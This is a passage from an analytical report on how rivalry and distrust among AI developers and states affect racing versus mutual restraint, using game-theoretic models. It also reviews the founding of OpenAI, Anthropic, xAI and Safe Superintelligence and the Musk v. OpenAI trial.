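which is the original solution with effective enmity in place of *e*. The same substitution works when teams know only their own capabilities, or none at all.

Suppose two developers do not care who wins and take equally effective precautions, but each mistakenly believes that the other is 70% as safe as itself. With public capabilities and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 27%, whereas it would be zero without the mistaken beliefs. Two developers that trust each other completely and have an enmity of 0.3 face the same 27% risk. If each developer also has an enmity of 0.1, the distrust raises the risk from 10% to 32%.

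How fast these developers work does not show whether they are enemies. One way to find out is to ask each how much it would mind losing to a rival that a trusted inspector had certified as equally careful. Askell and colleagues likewise list trust between developers separately from what a developer gains by breaking an agreement, because either low trust or a large gain can prevent cooperation by itself.

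### Why a worse catastrophe may not make anyone hold back

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models states that choose when to deploy AI as capable as people. Only the first state to deploy has any chance of keeping control, and that chance is small, but each state prefers it to certain doom. A state might make this choice because it expects its rival's AI to escape everyone's control (*k* = 0) or because it expects a rival in full control to destroy it (*e* = 1). Effective enmity is 1 in both cases, but better safety research would help only in the first.

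The paper also finds that the cost of a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to go first, because all states bear it alike. This looks inconsistent with the definition of enmity, which falls as disaster gets worse. The notation of Roussel and colleagues, with *W* for the winner's advantage and *C* for the harm from a catastrophe, helps to reconcile the two. In these terms, a developer's own win is worth more to it than its rival's by

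(*s*_A − *s*_B)(1 + *C*) + *s*_B*W*

If the two developers are equally safe, the first term is zero and *C* cancels out. If their safety levels differ, *C* matters. A worse catastrophe makes a careless developer more willing to let a careful rival win, and a careful developer more determined to beat a careless one.

Warnings about catastrophe therefore have a limited effect on developers that distrust each other. As *C* grows, enmity shrinks towards zero, but effective enmity cannot fall below 1 − *k*. In a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) where each side thinks the other is 70% as safe as itself (*k* = 0.7), effective enmity is 1 when *C* is 0, 0.37 when *C* is 9, and 0.31 when *C* is 99. It would still be 0.3 if both sides thought a disaster would be infinitely bad.

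### Relative gains between states

International relations scholars have long disagreed about whether states want to be better off (an absolute gain) or better off than others (a relative gain). Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that worry about relative gains makes cooperation harder than many theorists assume. He writes as a realist, and realists explain international politics by the lack of any authority above states to protect them. His opponents think international institutions can help self-interested states cooperate.

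Grieco's general claim is that states are "defensive positionalists", which fear that others will get ahead of them, though he allows that some want to be on top or to see others suffer. He cites the realist Kenneth Waltz, who pointed out that if a deal gives one state twice as much as another, the first might use the extra to damage or destroy the second. Waltz also thought that this risk can prevent a deal even if neither side has bad intentions, because neither can be sure what the other will want later. In terms of the six motives, Grieco's states act on fear even when they appear to care about rank.

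Grieco gives each state a sensitivity coefficient for gaps in gains. One can write the idea as

utility = own gain − *g* × (rival's gain − own gain)

where *g* is the coefficient. If a deal gives a state 10 and its rival 20, the state's utility is 10 − 10*g*, so it refuses when *g* is above 1. A state with the same coefficient would accept any deal that gave both sides the same positive gain.

His evidence includes a plan for European monetary union that broke down between 1972 and 1976. Studies he cites attribute the failure to worries in Britain, France, Ireland and Italy that they carried too much of the burden while West Germany gained too much. Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation until it worried less about its share of the gains compared with Sweden's. These cases are suggestive because the countries had little reason to fear attack from one another. But a government that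 complains of an unfair burden may object to the burden itself rather than to its partner's larger gain, and these cases don't clearly separate the two motives.

In the model Powell (1991) presents in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, a state's concern for relative gains depends on the constraints it faces. He thinks both sides of the dispute are wrong to trace differences in behaviour to differences in what states want. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) defends Powell by comparing states to firms. A firm charges more when it has no competitors, but economists don't conclude that it has become greedier.

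AI companies could act like enemies even if they care only about their own profits. Suppose two labs each want to maximize their profits over the next ten years. If a lead today lets one of them buy up the supply of chips, the other will refuse any deal that helps its competitor more than itself. If leads fade within months, it will accept such a deal. An outsider might infer that the labs are hostile in the first case and friendly in the second, but the only difference is how long a lead lasts. A developer's hostility therefore depends partly on what a winner can do to a loser, and should not be treated as a fixed trait.

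The number of competitors matters too. Snidal argues in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less among three or more. For example, suppose that a company compares itself with the average of its rivals and that *g* is 2. With a single rival, it refuses a deal that gives it 10 and the rival 20, because its utility would be 10 − 2 × (20 − 10) = −10. If it has four rivals and the other three get nothing, the rivals gain 5 on average. The company's utility is then 10 − 2 × (5 − 10) = 20, compared with 10 if it cared only about its own gain.

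Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. His results suggest that cooperation is harder in a contest between two states than in one among half a dozen companies, although extra teams usually increase the danger in the race model.

The three scholars debated these models in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument instead of testing it. He found Powell's model constructive but said it leaves out other important sources of concern about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Powell's point largely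 holds, since a model can leave out some reasons for caring about relative gains and still show that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what a state wants.

### Counting a rival's capability as a loss

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds rivalry directly into what a state wants. Each of two competing economies has the security utility

utility = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ is the rivalry coefficient. At ψ = 0.5, an economy would give up one unit of its own capability to deprive its rival of anything more than two. It would do so whether it feared an attack or merely wished the rival ill, so the coefficient cannot distinguish fear from spite. The paper applies the same reasoning to competing AI labs.

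The paper concludes that any ψ above zero pushes both sides to cut their AI safety work to the minimum, and describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The formula alone doesn't support this. An economy would race even at ψ = 0, because its own choice of speed affects only the first term and the formula gives no value to safety. If both sides increase their capability by the same amount *m*, each one's utility changes by (1 − ψ)*m*, so the race leaves both worse off only if ψ is above 1, and better off if ψ is below 1. Elsewhere, the paper does count the harm from misaligned AI, and adding that harm to the formula could create a dilemma at a lower ψ.

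Grieco's sensitivity coefficient *g* translates into a rivalry coefficient ψ of *g*/(1 + *g*), which is always below 1. A state that worries only about the gap between its gains and its rival's therefore never objects to equal gains, however large *g* is. A state with ψ above 1 is more hostile and would turn down a benefit because its rival would get the same.

The enmity that ψ implies depends heavily on how bad a disaster would be, which the paper leaves out. Suppose that the winner has a capability of 1 and the loser 0, and that a disaster leaves both with 0. A state then values its own win at 1, its rival's win at −ψ and disaster at 0, so its enmity is 1 + ψ. Taken literally, this means that any rivalry at all would make a state prefer disaster to defeat, which is surely not intended. If a disaster also costs the state an amount *D*, enmity becomes (1 + ψ)/(1 + *D*). With ψ at 0.5 and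 *D* at 14, enmity is only 0.1.

### Contests in which losers care who wins

In the simplest economic models of a contest, a loser gets nothing and does not care who wins. Linster extended these models to players who care which of their rivals wins. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti studied the same problem in auctions, such as a sale of nuclear weapons, where a country might pay a great deal to stop its neighbour from getting one.

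In a simple case worked out for this report, two companies compete, each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending, and there is no risk of disaster. Each company then spends a quarter of the difference between what it gets by winning and what it gets by losing. If a win is worth $100 billion, each spends $10 billion when losing is worth $60 billion, $25 billion when losing is worth nothing, and $30 billion when losing costs a company $20 billion, perhaps because the winner takes its existing customers.

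With three companies, lower enmity between two of them can help the rival they both most want to stop. Suppose that companies A, B and C each value their own win at 100. A and B value each other's win at 90 and C's at only 20, while C values a win by either of them at 20. In equilibrium, A and B spend about 11 each and C spends 20, which gives C a 48% chance of winning. If A and B disliked each other as much as they dislike C, all three would spend about 18 and C's chance would be 33%. C gains from the goodwill between A and B because each relies partly on the other to beat C. If A and B keep their goodwill but jointly choose the total spending that is best for the two of them combined, C's chance falls to 35%.

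## When low enmity makes mutual restraint stable

Mutual restraint is stable only while each developer prefers slowing down to racing when the others slow down too. Low enmity makes this more likely, because a developer that hardly minds losing to a rival gains little by overtaking one that has paused. How low enmity must be depends on how dangerous racing is, how well developers can monitor each other, and whether a pause ends with somebody winning.

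### A game of pausing or racing

Imagine two equally capable developers that each choose once whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice. If both pause, they spend the time on safety, and each then has an even chance of a safe win. If only one races, it is sure to win, with a 15% risk of disaster. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 25%, since a developer with a rival close behind cuts more precautions. The numbers are only an illustration. On the usual scale from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a developer's own safe win, they give these payoffs:

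| Developer's choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1 − *e*/2 | 0.85(1 − *e*) |
| Race | 0.85 | 0.75(1 − *e*/2) |

When the rival pauses, racing removes an even chance of losing, which is worth *e*/2, but adds a 15% risk of disaster. Pausing is therefore better if *e* is below 0.30. When the rival races, pausing means certain defeat but lowers the risk of disaster from 25% to 15%. Pausing is then better if 0.85(1 − *e*) is more than 0.75(1 − *e*/2), which is true when *e* is below 0.10/0.475, or about 0.21.

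When enmity is below 0.21, each developer pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Between 0.21 and 0.30, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each wants to pause if the other will and to race otherwise. Above 0.30, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race, although both would prefer a joint pause.

| Enmity | Both pause | Races alone | Pauses alone | Both race | Type of game |
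|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.765 | 0.713 | Pausing is always best |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.638 | 0.656 | Assurance game |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.525 | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the assurance game, the higher the enmity, the more a developer must trust its rival to pause before pausing itself. At an enmity of 0.22, a developer should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 10% likely to pause. This threshold rises to 43% at an enmity of 0.25 and 88% at 0.29.

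Doubts about a rival's competence can also make mutual restraint unstable. If two developers with an enmity of 0.25 each think the other's AI is only 90% as likely to be safe as their own in the same situation, their effective enmity rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.325. That turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though their actual enmity hasn't changed.

Enmity can also be low on one side only. If one developer has an enmity of 0.1 and the other 0.6, the hostile one races and the friendlier one pauses anyway, because it would rather lose than raise the risk of disaster from 15% to 25%. Its restraint lets the more hostile developer win. If the friendlier developer's enmity were 0.25, it would race too, and the risk would be the same as between two bitter enemies.

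The 0.30 threshold is twice the risk a lone racer takes. If developers thought racing alone carried a 5% risk, a joint pause would hold only up to an enmity of 0.10. The 0.21 threshold exists only because one racer is safer than two. If the risk were 15% whether one or both developers raced, a developer facing a racing rival would race at any enmity above zero, because pausing would not reduce the risk.

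### Four cases for rival states

Roussel and colleagues analyse a similar choice between two states, one of which may be ahead. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They assume that a state that pauses and wins causes no disaster, while one that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one. They base the 15% on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Those surveys asked about AI in general, not about racing as opposed to pausing, so the figure is a judgement. Assuming that a pause removes all risk also seems optimistic.

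There are four cases. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Trust, joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the follower races because that is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

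In their notation, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), where *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* the harm from a catastrophe. All four thresholds that separate the cases depend on *W* and *C* only through this fraction. For example, the follower pauses alongside a paused leader if

*W*/(1 + *C*) ≤ (1 − *s*)/(*p*(1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)))

where *s* is 0.85, *p* is the leader's chance of winning when both states do the same, and σ measures how much luck affects the result. One can therefore restate the four cases as ranges of enmity:

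| Situation | Safe Harmony | Trust | Subversion | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, σ = 0.1 | below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.39 | never | above 0.39 |
| Equal states, σ = 0.2 | below 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.57 | never | above 0.57 |
| Leader wins 88% of the time, σ = 0.1 | below 0.22 | never | 0.22 to 0.43 | above 0.43 |

Restraint is easier when luck plays a larger role, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins. A large lead eliminates the Trust case. At σ = 0.1, this happens once the leader's chance of winning passes about 79%. Beyond that point, the follower races because it is behind, so reassuring it does not help.

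Roussel and colleagues also compare a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with one in which the loser keeps some of the benefits (*W* = 0.7). For equal states with σ = 0.1, a joint pause becomes possible in the winner-takes-all race when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and becomes the only stable outcome at 8.9 times. When the loser keeps some of the benefits, these figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9. The enmity thresholds are the same in both races because *e* already reflects both the prize and the catastrophe.

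In their model, states can only pause completely or race at a 15% risk, which makes restraint look more stable than it is. Take two equal states with an enmity of 0.3 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each gets 0.85. A state that races against a paused rival gets 0.82, so it would rather pause. But a state that cuts its safety level only to 0.95 gets 0.856, so it gains by cheating slightly. If states can make cuts of any size, a full joint pause is stable only up to an enmity of 0.2, about half the 0.39 in the table. An inspector who could detect only outright racing would miss the smaller violations that states are most tempted to commit.

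Roussel and colleagues think restraint is becoming more likely because people increasingly regard uncontrolled AI as very costly. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. But in their model, restraint depends on the *C* of whoever decides, and President Trump's opposition to global regulation suggests that public worry has not yet been enough to bring it about.

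### Restraint between profit-seeking rivals

Developers in these games choose once and cannot react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time, and ask whether a slowdown like the one AI executives called for in September 2026 could last without government intervention. Each firm maximizes its own profits, with no goodwill towards the other, and a disaster would end both firms' profits.

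Each firm advances at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, representing progress in AI safety, advances at a constant speed *g*. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes past it, disaster can strike both at any moment, at a rate called the hazard. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

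If both firms race at full speed, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, they grow at *g*(α − β). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth, in exchange for the hazard. The results depend on how the hazard, averaged over the course of a race, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement of the kind studied keeps both at the safe pace permanently.
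- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the safe pace while its rival keeps racing. Once the hazard exceeds this cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

β is the closest thing in this model to enmity, though not the same, because both firms stay in business and nobody wins outright. A higher β makes restraint *easier* to sustain. Take *g* = 0.5 and α = 2. If β is 0.2, the cutoffs are 0.9 and 1, so at a hazard of 0.7 the firms race. If β is 1, the lower cutoff falls to 0.5, and at the same hazard they can hold back. When each firm's progress does more damage to the other, racing together is less profitable for both, and the threat to resume it is a stronger deterrent. The upper cutoff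 stays at 1, however, so the rivals can still end up in a race that both regret.

That threat works only if a firm discovers cheating before the cheater has built a lasting lead. With Fudenberg and Koh's example values (α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3) and a constant hazard, restraint holds if cheating goes unnoticed for up to 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only up to 0.09 when it is 0.6. Above the upper cutoff, restraint holds however long cheating goes unnoticed.

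A more serious problem is that both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about which systems are safe. A firm that sincerely thinks it is still below the threshold will keep racing, and a more cautious rival will see that as cheating and race too.

### When waiting offers no protection

The preemption model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leads to the opposite conclusion, that rivals deploy dangerous AI however bad a catastrophe would be. A state that deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π its AI is safe, and it receives a prize *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both states *D*. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

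first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so a state prefers to go first whenever π*V* exceeds *I*. Suppose π is 0.5, *V* is 50, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. The first state to deploy expects −35 and the other −50, so each wants to be first, even though it expects to lose by deploying. If *D* is 1,000, the payoffs are −485 and −500, and going first is still better by 15. The paper calls the range of prizes *V* where this happens the suicide region. It runs from 20 to 120 when *D* is 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when *D* is 1,000.

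Enmity in this example is about 0.29 when *D* is 100 and 0.04 when *D* is 1,000. The states rush at both values, because each assumes that if it waits, its rival will immediately deploy an equally dangerous AI. Waiting would then not reduce the danger, as in the pausing game when one racer is as dangerous as two.

But if neither state deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −35, so a state that was confident its rival would wait would wait too. In the model, the extra time would also make the AI safer. The suicide region is an assurance game in which both states expect the worst. The paper defends this expectation by arguing that the race has already begun, so a rival's acceleration is the default and no longer a choice anyone can deter. That may be true of some rivals, but it is an assumption about beliefs, and the cancellation of *D* does not prove it.

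The paper allows an exception when reliable monitoring shows that a rival cannot deploy for a long time. The leader would then stop hurrying and wait until deployment was worthwhile. The paper predicts that the danger would return near the end, when a state that sees its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. It proposes sharing the prize and making developers post money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate.

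### How much of the race is due to rivalry

Gan's model of competing labs gives an idea of how much risk low enmity could remove. In the model, three racing labs that each spend half their computing power on capability research reach AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. The rule allows them to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, but they still finish because Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months.

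The labs race partly because they are competing for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. The other cause is what Gan calls the hazard externality. A lab that speeds up gets all the benefit of arriving sooner, while the danger it adds falls on all three labs, and each considers only its own share. To measure the contest's effect, Gan removes the two causes one at a time, in both orders. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the possible improvement. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest then provides the remaining 39% of the improvement. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement.

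The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates is three times as responsive to any reason to hurry, including the prize. When Gan assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest's share is 69% if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average. At that level of danger, the externality matters slightly more than the contest.

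These payoffs also imply a value for enmity, though Gan does not calculate one. A lab that wins gets the prize plus the value of its business, a lab that loses keeps its business, and a catastrophe leaves it with nothing. Enmity is therefore the prize divided by the prize plus the business. In the baseline the prize is worth three times the business, so *e* is 0.75. Gan's results for smaller and larger prizes correspond to other values:

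| Enmity | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 0.33% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 49% |
| 0.75 (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Even at an enmity of zero, when the labs don't care who wins, the chance of catastrophe is twice what it would be under the common rule. This is because each lab still wants its own payoff sooner and ignores the danger to the others.

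One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs slows to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord, which asks each company for internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord sets no penalties and lets each lab choose its own speed, so Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, though audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work.

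That seems right for labs that differ only in speed. But real labs distrust each other, unlike Gan's. If an audit convinced a company that its rivals were as careful as it was, its effective enmity would fall, which can turn the pausing game from a prisoner's dilemma back into an assurance game. The accord is badly designed for this purpose because it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

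Gan's figures are all calibrated scenarios, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research, so the contest is strong partly by assumption. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that 50% share. Gan's formulas suggest that with so little danger, impatience and the externality would push labs past 50% even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than such general estimates, but a lab that believed the survey estimates would race in this model even at zero enmity.

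### Whether states face a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states racing towards superintelligence are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. They start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with their own survival. They conclude that anyone who accepts these assumptions should oppose a race, but they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

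If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, other nuclear powers would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it before it was finished. A state could avoid this danger only if its adversaries did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. Misunderstanding the stakes would contradict the assumption that states are well informed. Adversaries would be unlikely to miss such a large project. And if they thought they could win, the race would be close enough that the state might lose it. A superintelligence strong enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its creator if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might no longer answer to voters or courts.

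This reasoning works even at high enmity, because Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that nobody will build superintelligence. In the pausing game, somebody still wins after a joint pause, so hostile developers dislike pausing. Suppose instead that joint restraint preserves the status quo, which a state values at *Q*. If *Q* is more than 0.85, the state has no reason to race while its rival holds back, whatever its enmity. If racing alone also carried a 30% chance of a war as bad as disaster, a *Q* of 0.6 would be enough. Enmity still determines how much a state fears being cheated. When enmity is above 0.21, the state would race if it expected its rival to, so this is an assurance game at every enmity from 0.21 up to 1.

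The main doubt is whether states value the status quo that highly. A state that cares only about survival probably does, but one that wants supremacy may not. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote Amodei's call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and report that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. If *Q* is 0.7 and there is no danger of war, a state would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back.

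The decisive advantage is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and that others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If so, losing the race would be less terrible and enmity would be lower. But there would be less reason to attack a rival's project, and fear of such an attack is partly what makes the dilemma one of trust. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

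*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* raises another objection by contrasting its result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who find that mutual restraint is stable only when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In their model, states decide before the race starts. On this view, there may be a trust dilemma now that turns into a scramble later. Capability also matters, because Trust, one of the four cases Roussel and colleagues describe, disappears when one state is far enough ahead.

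If the dilemma is one of trust, states can solve it by checking on each other. Verification might be possible, but Katzke and Futerman's reason for expecting it to be easy looks weak now that companies develop their most capable systems as commercial products. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the ordinary economy, and they say verification has succeeded under these conditions before. But a frontier lab does all its work on the same chips, as Gan describes, so an inspector who counted chips could not tell a pause from a race. Rendall and colleagues also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing measures of its capabilities are imprecise.

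### Whether restraint requires low enmity

Restraint can be stable even without low enmity if cheating is likely to be detected. Suppose two developers with an enmity of 0.6 agree to pause. A developer that secretly races gets 0.85 if its rival doesn't notice, and 0.525 if the rival notices early enough to race on equal terms. Continuing to pause is worth 0.70, so the pause is stable if the chance of early detection is at least 46%. Even at an enmity of 1, a 74% chance would be enough.

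Low enmity is not sufficient either. Two developers with an enmity of 0.05 will race if they think that racing alone carries a 2% risk of disaster, because the threshold is then 0.04. The threshold depends on how much danger developers perceive, so those who see almost none will race even against rivals they like.

When both sides think racing is dangerous, lower enmity makes a pause easier to keep. The chance of detection needed to sustain the pause falls from 74% at an enmity of 1 to 46% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.4. At 0.30, the pause holds without detection as long as each side is confident the other will pause too, and below 0.21 it holds even without that confidence.

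## The argument that a safety-focused lab must be at the frontier

The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence all warned that AI could be catastrophic and then set out to build it. Roughly, they argued that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among those at the frontier. A developer could believe this with an enmity of zero, because distrusting its rivals' precautions is enough to give it a high effective enmity. But the founders' emails contain both distrust and enmity.

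### How OpenAI began

In May 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

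Altman didn't explain in his email what was wrong with Google, but Musk has given a reason. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he testified in 2026 that he once asked Larry Page, a Google co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Musk said Page replied that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

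This is Musk's own account of an old argument, given while he was suing a competitor. If it is accurate, Page could have considered a future in which AI replaces humanity a success, while Musk would have considered it a disaster. In that case, better safety tests at Google would not have reassured Musk, because he doubted that Google's leaders wanted to prevent the outcome he feared.

Musk's view of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, is closer to enmity. In February 2016 he wrote to Greg Brockman, another founder of OpenAI, that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He feared what DeepMind would do with an AI that worked. Nando de Freitas, who spent more than a decade at DeepMind, disagreed in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024).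 He called most of the emails' claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" and said its staff were simply scientists trying to do good. He had moved to Microsoft by then, but he was still defending his own past work.

Brockman expressed much less hostility in his early emails. In November 2015 he told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any particular company. Someone who fully held this view would have an enmity near zero.

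By 2017 the founders were worried about one another. That July, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a memo that building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across all subjects) required OpenAI to have the best AI results each year and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Meeting those requirements would take far more money than the nonprofit had, so the founders discussed starting a for-profit company. According to OpenAI (2024), which published the memo, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the chief executive post.

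Brockman and Sutskever objected in September. They wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create. They argued that it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk the means to become a dictator himself. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals. Musk replied that this was the final straw and stopped funding OpenAI. He left its board the following February.

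Brockman and Sutskever feared that OpenAI would succeed under Musk's control, just as he feared that DeepMind would succeed under Hassabis's. They did not accuse him of planning to skip safety tests. Within two years of helping start OpenAI to keep such power away from Google, they were using the same argument against its main donor.

### What the trial settled

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and each side attacked the other's motives under oath.

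Musk presented his concern as one of trust. Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026) quotes him as saying that having someone untrustworthy in charge of AI is "a very big danger for the whole world". Altman replied that Musk had wanted control for himself, and at one point wanted 90% of the shares. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026) reports Altman's account that the other founders once asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died, and Musk answered that control might pass to his children. Sutskever explained Musk's demands differently, saying that Musk believed his other businesses had suffered when he gave up some control of them.

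Musk's lawyer questioned Altman's motives too, by reading out what Brockman and Sutskever had asked in 2017. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that a group of investors led by xAI, Musk's AI company, offered to buy OpenAI in February 2025. Taylor found it odd that someone suing to protect a nonprofit would try to buy it for private investors.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) notes that the separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law remained open. In July Musk still intended to appeal.

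The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had acted lawfully, let alone whose motives were better. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, but a finding about a deadline can't confirm that. The trial mostly produced testimony from people with a stake in the result. The 2017 emails are better evidence because the founders did not write them for a court. They show that people who shared a stated mission did not trust one another to carry it out.

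### Why the other three labs began

Anthropic's founders were seven former leaders of OpenAI. Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Altman, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In a 2023 statement on safety, it added that the most serious dangers may appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so its researchers need such models.

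Musk announced xAI in July 2023. Its official aim was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*). Musk argued that this was also a safety plan, since an AI curious about the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Hagy (2023) observed in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were now racing each other to build a superintelligence that would save it.

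Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two partners. They said they would advance AI capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and would work on a single product to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Unlike Anthropic, which sells its models to pay for its research, they planned to reach superintelligence without competing for customers.

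The founders emphasise different parts of the argument, but a complete version needs five premises:

| Premise | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| Someone will build very powerful AI anyway | A forecast |
| Who leads changes the outcome | Enmity, a belief about safety, or both |
| This lab is safer than the likely alternative | A belief about safety |
| Its entry removes more danger than it adds | A forecast of how rivals will react |
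| It will stay careful under pressure | A forecast of its own behaviour |

Only the premise about who leads can reflect enmity. The truth of the other premises doesn't depend on how the lab feels about its rivals, though a lab with high enmity may find them easier to believe.

### Whether someone will build it anyway

This premise looks stronger now than when Altman relied on it in 2015, because several American and Chinese companies are close enough together that progress would continue if any one of them withdrew. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of his interview with *The Economist*, Musk said he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.

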